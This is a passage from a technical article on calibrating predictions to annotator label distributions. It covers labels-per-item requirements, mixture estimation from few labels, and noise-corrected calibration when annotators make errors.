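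On the artificial problem with one input feature, f*(x) is known exactly. It combines a slow trend with rapid oscillations that the network does not fully learn. The error in aleatoric uncertainty again fell as the snapshots grew.

### Is the spread within a group really ignorance?

In this theory, epistemic uncertainty is the spread of f*(x) among inputs that share a group. Many people mean something else by the term. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) remarks that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated and that their meanings change with context. An obvious objection is that the definition depends on how we form the groups and which inputs happen to fall into them.

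Ahdritz and colleagues accept the dependence on groups and argue that every form of calibration has it. They regard a predictor as a complete summary of what the algorithm has learned. On this view, two inputs receive the same prediction either because they are alike or because the algorithm has not learned the difference. Calibration must average over inputs that share a prediction, and the spread of f*(x) among them is what the predictor has missed.

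This is a good answer when the groups are the predictor's own. It is weaker for the 100 groups in the CIFAR-10H experiment, because such a coarse partition itself adds spread.

The epistemic part still depends on the population when the groups are the predictor's own. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a group of scans, of which half are evenly ambiguous and half are clear-cut, with the clear-cut scans split equally between the two labels. The epistemic part is 0.5 bits. At a hospital where 90% of such scans are ambiguous, it would be 0.1 bits, although the model is the same. A mixture calibrated at one hospital would be wrong at the other.

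Jessica Hullman raised a deeper objection in a 2024 statistics blog post, *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty by giving predictions*. Much like Bengs and colleagues, she thinks a distribution over probabilities has no ground truth, because it exists only in our conception of the problem. She still finds it useful to state higher-order uncertainty explicitly, for instance to communicate beliefs or find out why a model went wrong. A coauthor of the higher-order calibration paper replied in the comments that repeated labels often allow a reliable estimate of f*(x).

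That helps with the spread of f*(x) across a group, but Hullman has in mind a belief about one input. When a group contains a single input, its actual mixture has all its weight on one value of f*(x). A model that spreads its prediction over several values is then miscalibrated by definition, even if that spread accurately reflects its uncertainty about the input.

The guarantee also does not cover inputs from outside the population. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as unfamiliarity, so a model should be uncertain about any input unlike its training data. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this reasonable in some cases but not in general, since a model can also be ignorant about ordinary inputs. Their method assigns an unfamiliar image to the group its prediction falls into and gives it that group's mixture, even if the mixture fits badly. They list detecting unfamiliar inputs as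 an open question.

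## How many labels per item and how many items are needed

The number of labels per item limits what we can learn about f*(x), however many items we collect. The minimum number of labels needed per item depends on the goal.

| Goal | Labels per item |
|---|---|
| Calibration on average | 1, from a randomly chosen annotator |
| Variance of f*(x) in each group | 2 |
| First k moments of f*(x) in each group | k |
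| Shannon entropy split | More as the tolerated error shrinks |
| Whole mixture | No fixed number is enough in general |

The number of items then determines how precisely we can estimate these quantities.

### Two mixtures that differ only with four labels

Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for every item in two groups. In the two-value group, f*(x) is 0.25 for half the items and 0.75 for the other half. In the three-value group, it is 0 for an eighth of the items, 0.5 for three quarters and 1 for the remaining eighth. The table gives the percentage of items with each number of positive labels.

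| Labels per item | Group | 0 positives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both | 31.3 | 37.5 | 31.3 | – | – |
| 3 | Both | 21.9 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 21.9 | – |
| 4 | Two-value | 16.0 | 23.4 | 21.1 | 23.4 | 16.0 |
| 4 | Three-value | 17.2 | 18.8 | 28.1 | 18.8 | 17.2 |

With two or three labels per item, the groups produce identical data, so no number of items is enough to tell them apart. With four labels, about 250 items are enough to identify the group correctly 95% of the time.

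The distribution of k-snapshots depends only on the first k moments of f*(x). Both groups have a mean of 0.5, a second moment of 0.3125 and a third moment of 0.21875, but the fourth moment is 0.160 in the two-value group and 0.172 in the three-value group.

Whether the difference matters depends on how we measure uncertainty. The Brier uncertainty, 4p(1 − p), scaled to have a maximum of 1, is 0.75 for every item in the two-value group. In the three-value group, it is 1 for three quarters of the items and 0 for the rest, so the average is also 0.75. The averages must agree because they depend only on the first two moments, which are the same in both groups. But the average Shannon entropy is 0.81 bits in the two-value group and 0.75 bits in the three-value group.

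These two groups are the extreme cases, because the classical theory of moments implies that every mixture with the same mean and variance has an average Shannon entropy between 0.75 and 0.81 bits. Two labels per item therefore can't determine the average entropy exactly, but here they narrow it to within about 0.03 bits of the midpoint.

### How close snapshots come to the whole mixture

The post-hoc method of Ahdritz and colleagues uses the observed snapshots as its predicted mixture. They prove that a predictor with a kth-order calibration error of ε has a higher-order calibration error of at most

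ε + |Y|/(2√k),

where |Y| is the number of classes and the errors are Wasserstein distances on a scale from 0 to 2.

The proof pairs each f*(x) with a snapshot drawn from it. If a class has probability p, its share of the snapshot has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k), which is at most 1/(2√k). Summing this bound over the classes gives the second term.

With two classes, that term is 0.71 for two labels, 0.32 for ten and 0.1 for a hundred. With ten classes, it is above 2 for six labels or fewer, which guarantees nothing, and it falls to 0.1 only at 2,500 labels. It is this large partly because the proof treats every class as if its probability were 0.5, even though the ten probabilities must add up to 1. Using that constraint reduces the term to √(|Y| − 1)/√k, which reaches 0.1 at 900 labels. With the about 50 labels per image in CIFAR-10H, the reduced term is still 0.42, although the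 actual error is much smaller for images on which annotators nearly all agree.

### How many items each group needs

Matching the distribution of k-snapshots is an easier goal than recovering the mixture. If S is the number of possible snapshots, Ahdritz and colleagues prove that

N ≥ 2(S ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε²

items in a group are enough to bring the kth-order calibration error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and a failure rate of 5%, this gives the following numbers.

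| Classes | Labels per item | Possible snapshots | Items per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 3 | 220 | 31,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 2,002 | 278,000 |

The failure rate applies to each group separately. For 95% confidence across 100 groups at once, each group would need about 900 more items.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses the stricter total variation distance and requires every possible set of snapshots to have nearly the right frequency. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, the 100 groups averaged only 50 calibration images each, but estimates of aleatoric uncertainty still improved steadily with more labels.

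For two classes, we can bound the Wasserstein distance directly. Its expected value is at most 1/√N, and replacing one item changes it by at most 2/N. By a standard concentration inequality, about 1,200 items are therefore enough for any number of labels per item. Ahdritz and colleagues mention similar bounds for more than two classes, but those grow exponentially with the number of classes.

### Labels and items for an entropy estimate

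For Brier uncertainty with two classes, Ahdritz and colleagues show that two labels per item and

128(4 ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε²

items per group are enough. With an error of 0.1 and a failure rate of 5%, that is about 74,000 items.

A direct estimate needs far fewer, about 740 pairs of labels by Hoeffding's inequality. The average Brier uncertainty is twice the rate at which two labels disagree, so we only need to know this rate to within 0.05. The larger number comes from first requiring the whole snapshot distribution to be accurate to within ε/8.

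Shannon entropy is harder because its curve becomes infinitely steep near 0 and 1. The proof approximates the curve with a polynomial of degree k, whose average can be computed from the first k moments. The required k grows in proportion to (1/ε)^1.39, so halving the error takes about 2.6 times as many labels per item. The polynomial's coefficients can also grow exponentially with k, so the moments must be estimated very precisely. As a result, the number of items needed is exponential in (1/ε)^1.39, and the theorem does not give the constants.

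This guarantee covers the worst case, and the two-value and three-value groups show that a few labels can give much better results than it guarantees. Even so, Ahdritz and colleagues recommend Brier uncertainty for most practical purposes. The Brier estimate is much simpler, and with two classes the two curves are never more than about 0.11 apart.

### Recovering a mixture from a few coin flips

Statisticians have studied the same problem with coins. Each of N coins has its own unknown probability of heads, and we flip each one t times. The goal is to recover the distribution of these probabilities, but not necessarily to match each probability to its coin. Each coin corresponds to an item in a group, each flip to a label, and each coin's probability of heads to f*(x).

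The simplest method treats each coin's share of heads as its probability and makes a histogram. Its error is proportional to 1/√t, even with unlimited coins. If every coin is fair and we flip each one ten times, the share of heads is off by 0.12 on average. More coins only give a more precise picture of this spread, which is due entirely to chance. (Errors in this literature are Wasserstein distances on a scale from 0 to 1, half as large as those of Ahdritz and colleagues.)

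Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, reduced the error to the order of 1/t with enough coins. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the first t moments from the counts of heads, with the formula given earlier for snapshots.
2. Choose a fine grid of possible probabilities between 0 and 1.
3. Use linear programming to find the weights on the grid whose moments come closest to the estimates.

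The moment method works better than the histogram because it accounts for the spread that chance adds. If two flips per coin give the same even split as the label pairs for the ambiguous X-rays, the histogram spreads the coins' estimated probabilities of heads over 0, 0.5 and 1. With many coins, the moment method puts nearly all of these probabilities near 0.5. So a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair too.

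No method can improve on the 1/t rate when t is fixed. Tian and colleagues show that two distributions can share their first t moments and still be at least 1/(2t) apart, so every method must have an average error of at least 1/(4t) on some distribution. With three labels, that is 0.083. The two-value and three-value groups give a stronger bound. They produce the same data with three labels but are 0.25 apart, so any method has an average error of at least 0.125 on one of them.

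The upper bound, π/t plus a term that grows roughly as 3^t/√N, is much less useful for small numbers of labels. With three labels (t = 3), π/t alone is above 1, the largest possible distance. The theorem therefore establishes the rate but doesn't give a usable sample size. However, the method also performed well on data from politics, sports and biology.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, analysed an older method, which chooses the mixture that makes the observed counts most probable. This is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it efficiently. The errors shrink at these rates:

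| Method | t up to about log N | Larger t |
|---|---|---|
| Raw histogram | 1/√t | 1/√t |
| Moment matching | 1/t | Fails, because the high moments are too noisy |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/t | 1/√(t log N) |

The table leaves out constants and the histogram's additional error from having finitely many coins. Vinayak and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, so no method can improve on the maximum likelihood rates by more than a constant factor. With more than about log N labels per item, which is about 14 for a million items, adding items helps very little. Going from a thousand items to a million reduces the error only by a factor of √2. The proof of the second rate requires t to be below about N^(2/9), or roughly 20 for a million items, but Vinayak and colleagues believe the rate holds for much larger t.

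Maximum likelihood also handles counts that no mixture could produce exactly. If two labels disagree on 55% of items, the moment formulas give a negative variance, because independent labels are expected to disagree at most half the time. If half the remaining items have two positive labels and half have two negative labels, maximum likelihood estimates a probability of 0.5 for every item in the group. However, several mixtures can fit equally well, as the two-value and three-value groups do with three labels.

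One could apply this method within each group of a classifier instead of using the raw snapshots as the mixture. The gain could be large with many items and few labels per item, but the guarantees cover only two classes and require a sufficiently large N, and a group may contain only 50 items.

### How many annotators help when training a model

Kohli measured how many labels per item a language model needs to learn the annotator distribution. He used the 3,113 ChaosNLI items about whether one statement follows from another, with 2,179 for training and 467 each for validation and testing. For each training item, he drew 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 labels and trained DeBERTa-v3 on the share of those labels in each category. He did 25 runs for each number of labels, combining five random starting points with five sets of draws.

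He judged the models by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the distribution of all 100 annotators' labels and by entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is more uncertain about items on which people disagree more. The percentages are shares of the improvement gained by training with all 100 labels instead of the majority vote.

| Labels per training item | KL divergence | Improvement | Entropy correlation | Improvement |
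|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 100 | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

KL divergence levels off at about 10 labels, but entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mainly on the probability of the most common answer, and a few labels are enough to estimate that well. Entropy also depends on the rarer answers. The entropy of three labels correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.85 for 20 labels.

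The pattern was similar for another language model and for a dataset of 990 conversations rated for safety. On the safety data, three labels per item gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The exact thresholds may not carry over to other tasks, especially since Nie and colleagues selected the ChaosNLI items for disagreement. Kohli also used all 100 labels of each validation item to decide when to stop training, so each result required more labels than its row shows.

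Label smoothing softens every majority label by the same amount, so comparing it with training on the full label distributions shows how much of the gain comes from knowing which items are disputed. Smoothing at five strengths gave entropy correlations between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as majority-vote training. Training on the full distributions gave 0.64.

Smoothing did much better on KL divergence, reducing it from 0.226 to 0.175 at the best strength, compared with 0.136 for the full distributions. More than half the improvement therefore came from making the model less confident everywhere, which requires no additional labels. This helps explain why three labels seem to do so well on this measure.

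With the strongest smoothing, the KL divergence on the most disputed third of the items was 0.143, slightly better than the 0.167 from training on the full distributions. On the clearest third, it was much worse, at 0.265 compared with 0.121.

Adding a small constant to each class's count can reduce the number of labels needed per item. With only three or five annotators, often none of them chooses a rare class, so the training target gives it a probability of zero. Kohli added 1/3 to the count of each of the three classes before computing the shares. With ten labels per item, this reduced the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, which is nearly the value obtained with 100 labels. The entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, but this change could be due to chance, and the correlation remained below the 0.640 obtained with 100 labels.

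### The bias from treating a few labels as the true distribution

Studies often use the share of annotators who chose a class as f*(x) when they test a model. This makes a model's squared error look too large. Let p be the true probability for an item and p̂ the share of positives among m independent labels. The share has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/m, so for any prediction s,

E[(s − p̂)²] = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)/m.

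The last term is sampling noise. For an item with p = 0.5, it is 0.083 with three labels and 0.005 with fifty. Even a perfect model would therefore have an apparent squared error of 0.083 on such items with three labels each. The noise adds the same amount to every model's error on average, so it does not favour one model over another, but it does distort comparisons between datasets with different numbers of labels per item.

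The same noise makes aleatoric uncertainty look too small:

E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/m).

The table shows both effects for the earlier example of 1,000 items, where f*(x) had a variance of 0.06 and the label noise was 0.15.

| | True value | From 3 labels | From 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of f*(x) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.063 |
| Label noise | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.147 |

With three labels per item, the raw shares make epistemic uncertainty look nearly twice as large as it is. Lee and Barber's estimate of the squared error subtracts the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1), and the same subtraction removes the sampling noise from the variance of the shares. To estimate the label noise, we multiply the average of p̂(1 − p̂) by m/(m − 1).

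No such correction is exact for Shannon entropy, because the expected value of any function of m labels is a polynomial in p of degree at most m, and entropy is not a polynomial. With many labels, the entropy of the shares is too low by about (K − 1)/(2m) nats, and the measured KL divergence from the annotators is too high by the same amount. Here K is the number of classes, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.

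This bias probably explains why KL divergence rose when Kohli, as a check, trained models on labels from 80 of the 100 annotators and tested them against the other 20. The divergence rose from 0.136 to 0.171 for the model trained on label distributions, and by a similar amount for the best smoothed model. With three classes, the bias should be about 0.01 with 100 labels and 0.05 with 20, so we would expect a rise of about 0.04 even if the models were equally good.

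### More items or more labels per item

With a fixed budget, every additional label on one item means fewer labelled items. If the goal is to estimate the average of f*(x) in a group, one label per item is always at least as good as any other choice. With n items and m labels each, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(f*(x)) + E[f*(x)(1 − f*(x))]/m]/n.

If the total number of labels is B = nm, this equals

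[m Var(f*(x)) + E[f*(x)(1 − f*(x))]]/B,

which rises with m unless f*(x) is the same for every item. Labels for different items are independent, whereas a second label for the same item partly repeats what the first one told us.

More than two labels per item are often best for estimating the variance of f*(x). The table shows the total number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.01 in the two-value and three-value groups. The figures come from the usual large-sample formulas, with the variance estimated from all pairs of labels for each item.

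| Labels per item | Mean, either group | Variance, two-value group | Variance, three-value group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 | 3,125 | 1,172 | 1,172 |
| 3 | 3,750 | 820 | 820 |
| 4 | 4,375 | 703 | 781 |
| 10 | 8,125 | 547 | 1,276 |

In the two-value group, every item is equally far from the mean, so a few thoroughly labelled items are enough to estimate the variance. In the three-value group, most items are exactly at the mean and a quarter are far from it, so we need many items to estimate how common the distant ones are, and four labels per item is best. Since we don't know the mixture in advance, three to five labels per item seems a reasonable compromise. If new items are expensive to obtain, as medical scans may be, the best number of labels per item is higher.

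Experiments on ranking systems agree with the formula for the mean. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared rating n documents once each with rating n/2 documents twice each, and found that single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones for comparing two options if the budget is large enough.

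For other goals, it is better to decide how many labels to collect for each item as the labels come in. Lee and Valiant (2021), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*, studied how to estimate the share of items that most annotators would label positive. They assumed that f*(x) is always at least Δ away from 0.5, so about 1/Δ² labels give a fairly reliable answer for an item, and each further label helps less. If positive items are rare, the best strategy stops early on items that look negative and collects more labels for those that look positive. To estimate a share ρ to within ε, it needs on the order of ρ/(ε²Δ²) labels in total, and they proved that no strategy can reduce this by more than a constant factor.

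Fewer labels can also be enough when only the majority vote matters, because later votes often can't change the result or are unlikely to. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, predicted which annotators' answers would probably disagree with the majority and cancelled those requests. On two image datasets, this removed over 35% of the repeated labels while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority votes. This policy would harm estimates of f*(x), because it selectively removes the disagreement we want to measure.

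There is no general answer yet for how to divide a fixed number of labels between more items and more labels per item when training a classifier. Both Kohli and Ahdritz et al. leave this as an open problem. Labeling a new item gives the model a new input as well as another label, which is a reason to prefer more items. Kohli's experiment can't settle the question because he kept the items fixed. Three labels per training item came to about 6,500 labels and 100 came to about 218,000, but he did not test what a model would learn from 218,000 labels spread over more items.

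The labels also need not be divided evenly among items. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) studies training sets in which some examples have several labels, some have one and some have none, with the total number of labels held fixed. Post-hoc calibration allows a similar arrangement. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, only the 5,000 calibration images needed repeated labels. Five labels per image would take 25,000 labels for this set, compared with 225,000 for the 45,000 training images.

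## Calibrating to a true class when every annotator makes mistakes

Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for every scan in a group, and two annotators label each scan for fractures. Both labels are positive for 41% of the scans and both are negative for another 41%. The annotators disagree on the other 18%, with only the first label positive for 9% and only the second positive for 9%.

These numbers fit two accounts. In one, the annotators' labels are the outcome. Half the scans have a 0.9 probability of a positive label and half have a 0.1 probability, so two positives occur with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. In the other, half the scans show a fracture and half don't, and each annotator independently mislabels 10% of them. The calculation is the same, because a positive label has probability 0.9 if there is a fracture and 0.1 if there isn't.

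More labels per scan do not help. With k labels, the probability of exactly j positives is

C(k, j) × [0.5 × 0.9^j × 0.1^(k−j) + 0.5 × 0.1^j × 0.9^(k−j)]

under both accounts. With a thousand labels per scan, we could sort the scans into two kinds almost perfectly, but we still wouldn't know whether the 10% minority on each scan was wrong or had a legitimate opinion. The answer matters for a model that can tell the two kinds apart.

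| | Target: annotator distribution | Target: true class |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction for the first kind | 0.9 | 1 |
| Best prediction for the second kind | 0.1 | 0 |
| Variance a better model could remove | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Variance that would remain | 0.09 | 0 |

The choice of target must be based on knowledge of the task, such as whether a later scan could show which annotators were right. Hanada and Futami choose the true class as the target.

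### Independence given the input and given the true class

The methods for pairs and k-snapshots require labels that are independent given the input, while methods that estimate annotators' error rates usually require labels that are independent given the true class. Neither condition implies the other in general, but both hold in the second account, because the scan determines the true class and nothing else about the scan affects the errors.

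If some fractures are harder to see than others, the annotators' labels can be independent given the scan but not given the true class. When one annotator misses a fracture, that fracture is more likely to be hard to see, so a second annotator is more likely to miss it too.

The reverse can happen if the annotators know something the model doesn't. Suppose two doctors have examined each patient, while the model sees only a scan that leaves a 50% chance of a fracture. If each doctor is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, their labels are independent given the true class. But given only the scan, the labels have a covariance of 0.16, and the pairs again occur at 41%, 9%, 9% and 41%. As with other shared influences, applying the pair identity would wrongly count this covariance as variance of f*(x).

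### The corrected label

For each annotator, let a be the probability of a positive label when the true class is negative (the false-positive rate), and let b be the probability of a positive label when the true class is positive. The false-negative rate is 1 − b. If a group contains a share m of true positives, the annotator gives a positive label with probability

a + (b − a)m.

Hanada and Futami invert this relation. They replace each label A with the corrected label

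U = (A − a)/(b − a).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, a positive label becomes 1.125 and a negative one becomes −0.125. These values are not probabilities, but their expected value equals the true label. It is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 when the true class is positive, and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 when it is negative.

Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for a group in which 80% of the scans show a fracture. These annotators label 74% of the scans positive, so the model looks overconfident by 0.06. The average corrected label is (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8, which matches the prediction.

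The correction requires a and b to be the same at every predicted probability. If we already know the error rates, it doesn't require the annotators to be independent of each other.

### Why more items or a majority vote do not remove the bias

Labelling more scans only makes the 74% estimate more precise. A majority vote changes the error rates but has the same kind of bias. If three independent annotators each have a 10% error rate, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. In the group where 80% of scans have fractures, the majority label is positive with probability 0.028 + 0.944 × 0.8 = 0.783.

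Hanada and Futami prove the general rule for any fixed way of combining the votes, provided the votes don't depend on the model's prediction once we know the true class. Let c₀ be the average combined vote for items whose true class is negative, and c₁ the average for items whose true class is positive. In a group where a fraction m of the items are truly positive, the average combined vote is c₀ + (c₁ − c₀)m. This equals m for every possible m only if c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1.

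Adding annotators reduces the bias if they are independent and each is right more than half the time on both classes. Otherwise, voting can increase the bias. For example, if every annotator misses 60% of fractures, the majority misses even more. The corrected label still works in this case because it only requires b to differ from a.

Bayes' rule can turn the votes into a probability of a fracture, but a group's average can be wrong if the calculation starts from the overall share of fractures instead of the group's own share. Suppose half of all scans show a fracture and one annotator has a 10% error rate. A positive label then gives a probability of 0.9 and a negative one gives 0.1. In the group with 80% fractures, 74% of the labels are positive, so the average is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692, which is further from 0.8 than the raw labels' average of 0.74. Starting from 80% would give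 the right average, but we can't do that because the group's share is what we are trying to estimate.

### The noise-corrected ECE and its three errors

The noise-corrected ECE (NC-ECE) is the ordinary binned ECE computed with corrected labels instead of observed ones. When each item has several labels, the method first takes a weighted average of the corrected labels. The best weights for independent annotators are inversely proportional to the variance of each annotator's corrected labels around the true class. This variance is 0.14 for an annotator with a 10% error rate and 1.31 for one with a 30% error rate, so the first gets about nine times the weight of the second.

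Hanada and Futami bound the difference between the NC-ECE and the model's actual calibration error by the sum of three terms:

- **Binning.** The error from opposite gaps cancelling within a bin is at most the bin width times the fastest rate at which the calibration gap changes with the prediction.
- **Sampling.** With M bins and n items, this term is √(2(M ln 2 + ln(2/η))/n) divided by b − a, where η is the chance that the bound fails. For ten bins, 10,000 items and η = 0.05, it is 0.058 if b − a is 0.8 and 0.115 if b − a is 0.4.
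- **Error rates.** If the estimates of a and b are off by up to 0.01, this adds up to 0.01/(b − a), with the estimated rates in the denominator. Evaluating the model on more items does not reduce it.

The last two expressions assume that all annotators have the same b − a. If the number of bins grows in proportion to n^(1/3) and the error rates are estimated from a similar number of items, the total error falls as n^(−1/3), the same rate as in existing bounds for binned ECE with correct labels. Poor annotators therefore make the estimate less precise but don't change the rate.

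### Estimating the error rates from two annotators

In practice, the error rates are usually unknown, and we cannot determine them from one annotator's labels. Suppose the model's predictions z are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the annotator gives a positive label with probability 0.35 + 0.3z. This fits error rates of 20% and a calibration error of 0.125, but it equally fits error rates of 10% and a calibration error of 0.156.

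Two annotators aren't enough either if we ignore the predictions. The opening data fit two annotators who are each wrong 10% of the time. They also fit a perfect first annotator and a second who is wrong 18% of the time.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this problem for two medical tests given to two populations. Each population has four possible pairs of results, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply six independent numbers. There are also six unknowns, namely four error rates and the share of sick people in each population. The solution requires that

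- the tests' errors are independent given the true class
- each test has the same error rates in both populations
- the populations have different shares of sick people

Hanada and Futami use low and high model predictions as the two populations. For simplicity, the following example assumes that both annotators have the same error rates.

| | Low predictions | High predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels from each annotator | 26% | 74% |
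| Both labels positive | 17% | 65% |

If q is the rate of positive labels in a group, the probability of two positives is (a + b)q − ab. This gives two equations:

0.17 = 0.26(a + b) − ab
0.65 = 0.74(a + b) − ab

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a + b = 1, and substituting back gives ab = 0.09. The only two numbers with this sum and product are 0.1 and 0.9. Solving q = a + (b − a)m for m then gives 20% and 80% as the shares of true positives. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, but the two shares must differ. If they are close, small sampling errors in the label frequencies cause large errors in the estimated rates.

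Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, respectively. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

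That is close agreement, but the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study and can't be used to check the false-positive rates. The independence assumption is also doubtful. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests detect a reaction in the skin of the arm.

### Estimating the error rates from three annotators

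With three annotators, the labels alone are enough. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard model for this case, in which each annotator has fixed error rates and the labels are independent given the true class. With more than two classes, each annotator has a table with the probability of every label for every true class. The fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation (EM), has four steps:

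1. Start with a guess at the error rates and the share of true positives.
2. For each item, compute the probability that its true class is positive, given its labels.
3. Re-estimate the share of true positives and each annotator's error rates, using these probabilities as weights.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Each round fits the labels at least as well as the one before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is not the best.

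The third annotator helps because it adds comparisons. Under the model, the covariance between annotators 1 and 2 is

m(1 − m)(b₁ − a₁)(b₂ − a₂),

and the other two pairs have covariances of the same form. If annotator 1 were perfect and the other two were each wrong 18% of the time, annotators 2 and 3 would disagree with each other on about 30% of items. If all three were wrong 10% of the time, every pair would disagree on 18%. The frequency of three positive labels then settles m, the share of true positives.

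With any number of annotators, it remains ambiguous which class is which. If we swap the names of the two classes, annotators who are right 90% of the time become annotators who are wrong 90% of the time, and the model fits the labels equally well. The usual solution is to assume that at least one annotator gives positive labels more often to true positives than to true negatives. We cannot confirm this from the labels, so the method would not detect a mistake that most annotators make consistently across a whole class.

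### When annotators make the same mistakes

If two annotators always copy a third, who is wrong 30% of the time, all three always agree. The model then estimates an error rate of zero for each of them. More generally, the model overestimates the accuracy of annotators who share mistakes.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, tested the three-annotator method on three hearing tests taken by 666 people whose true hearing status was known. The method estimated that hearing was impaired in 54% of cases, when the actual figure was 42%. By their formulas, the second test had a false-positive rate of about 13%, when the actual rate was 36%. The method assigned impairment a probability of at least 0.78 whenever two of the three tests were positive. Diagnosing impairment from two positive tests missed 30% of the impaired cases and misdiagnosed 42% of the unimpaired ones.

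The three test results alone could not have revealed the problem. Three annotators give seven independent frequencies for estimating seven unknowns, which leaves none for testing the independence assumption. Two annotators and two groups have the same limitation. Four annotators give 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so some checks are possible.

Adding more annotators does not make them independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies language models that act as annotators and may share training data, designs and weaknesses. It proves that even when each judge is right more often than chance, the error rate of a method that assumes independence need not approach zero as judges are added. In the paper's example, nearly all the judges sometimes give the same wrong answer, and the method treats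 their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A method given the pattern of dependence can reach an error rate of zero in the limit by treating strong agreement in either direction as a sign of one class and an even split as a sign of the other.

### Recalibrating to the true class

Once we have corrected labels, we can use them for post-hoc calibration. For temperature scaling or Platt scaling, Hanada and Futami minimise the log loss with the corrected label U in place of the observed one:

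−U log p − (1 − U) log(1 − p).

Since log loss is linear in the label, the expected loss equals the loss on the true class. Because U can be below 0 or above 1, the loss can be negative and may have no minimum. The method therefore limits the temperature or the Platt parameters to a fixed range.

For histogram binning, the new prediction is the bin's average corrected label, clipped to the range [0, 1]. If a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and 4% of the labels in a bin are positive, the corrected average is (0.04 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.075, so the prediction becomes 0.

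With enough data and accurate error rates, a temperature or Platt fit achieves nearly the lowest log loss on the true class that its family of adjustments allows, but this does not guarantee a lower ECE. With histogram binning, the ECE is guaranteed to approach zero as the calibration set grows and the error-rate estimates improve. This holds however smoothly or abruptly the miscalibration varies.

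### Experiments with simulated annotators

In a toy experiment, Hanada and Futami measured how accurately the NC-ECE recovers a known calibration error. Three simulated annotators had error rates between 6% and 18%. With 8,000 items, the estimate was off by about 0.4 percentage points on average for two miscalibrated models, whose true ECEs were 9.0% and 8.3%. For a perfectly calibrated model, it was off by 1.3 points. The NC-ECE averages absolute gaps, so random variation makes it positive even when the true error is zero.

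These estimates used the same items to learn the error rates and to compute the ECE. Using half the items for each step made the estimates less accurate. An ECE based on majority votes did nearly as well for one of the miscalibrated models. At these error rates, the majority is wrong on only 3% to 4% of items, so there is little bias to correct.

The recalibration experiment used four public datasets on income, credit default, mortgages and medical spending. The researchers trained six kinds of classifier on the original labels, then simulated two, three or four annotators who changed those labels at random, with error rates from 2% to 30%. The naive methods fit the average annotation, while the corrected methods fit labels corrected using estimated error rates. The table gives the ECE against the original labels, in per cent.

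| Method | ACSIncome | CreditDefault | HMDA | MEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 6.58 | 8.43 | 6.44 | 10.65 |
| Naive temperature scaling | 12.22 | 12.50 | 15.33 | 19.12 |
| Corrected temperature scaling | 3.00 | 5.54 | 4.44 | 12.09 |
| Naive Platt scaling | 12.31 | 10.09 | 14.01 | 11.76 |
| Corrected Platt scaling | 2.35 | 2.37 | 1.96 | 3.37 |
| Naive histogram binning | 9.17 | 9.06 | 11.39 | 10.56 |
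| Corrected histogram binning | 0.80 | 1.51 | 0.79 | 2.39 |

Naive recalibration increased the ECE in 11 of 12 cases. Corrected histogram binning reduced it by about 80% or more on every dataset.

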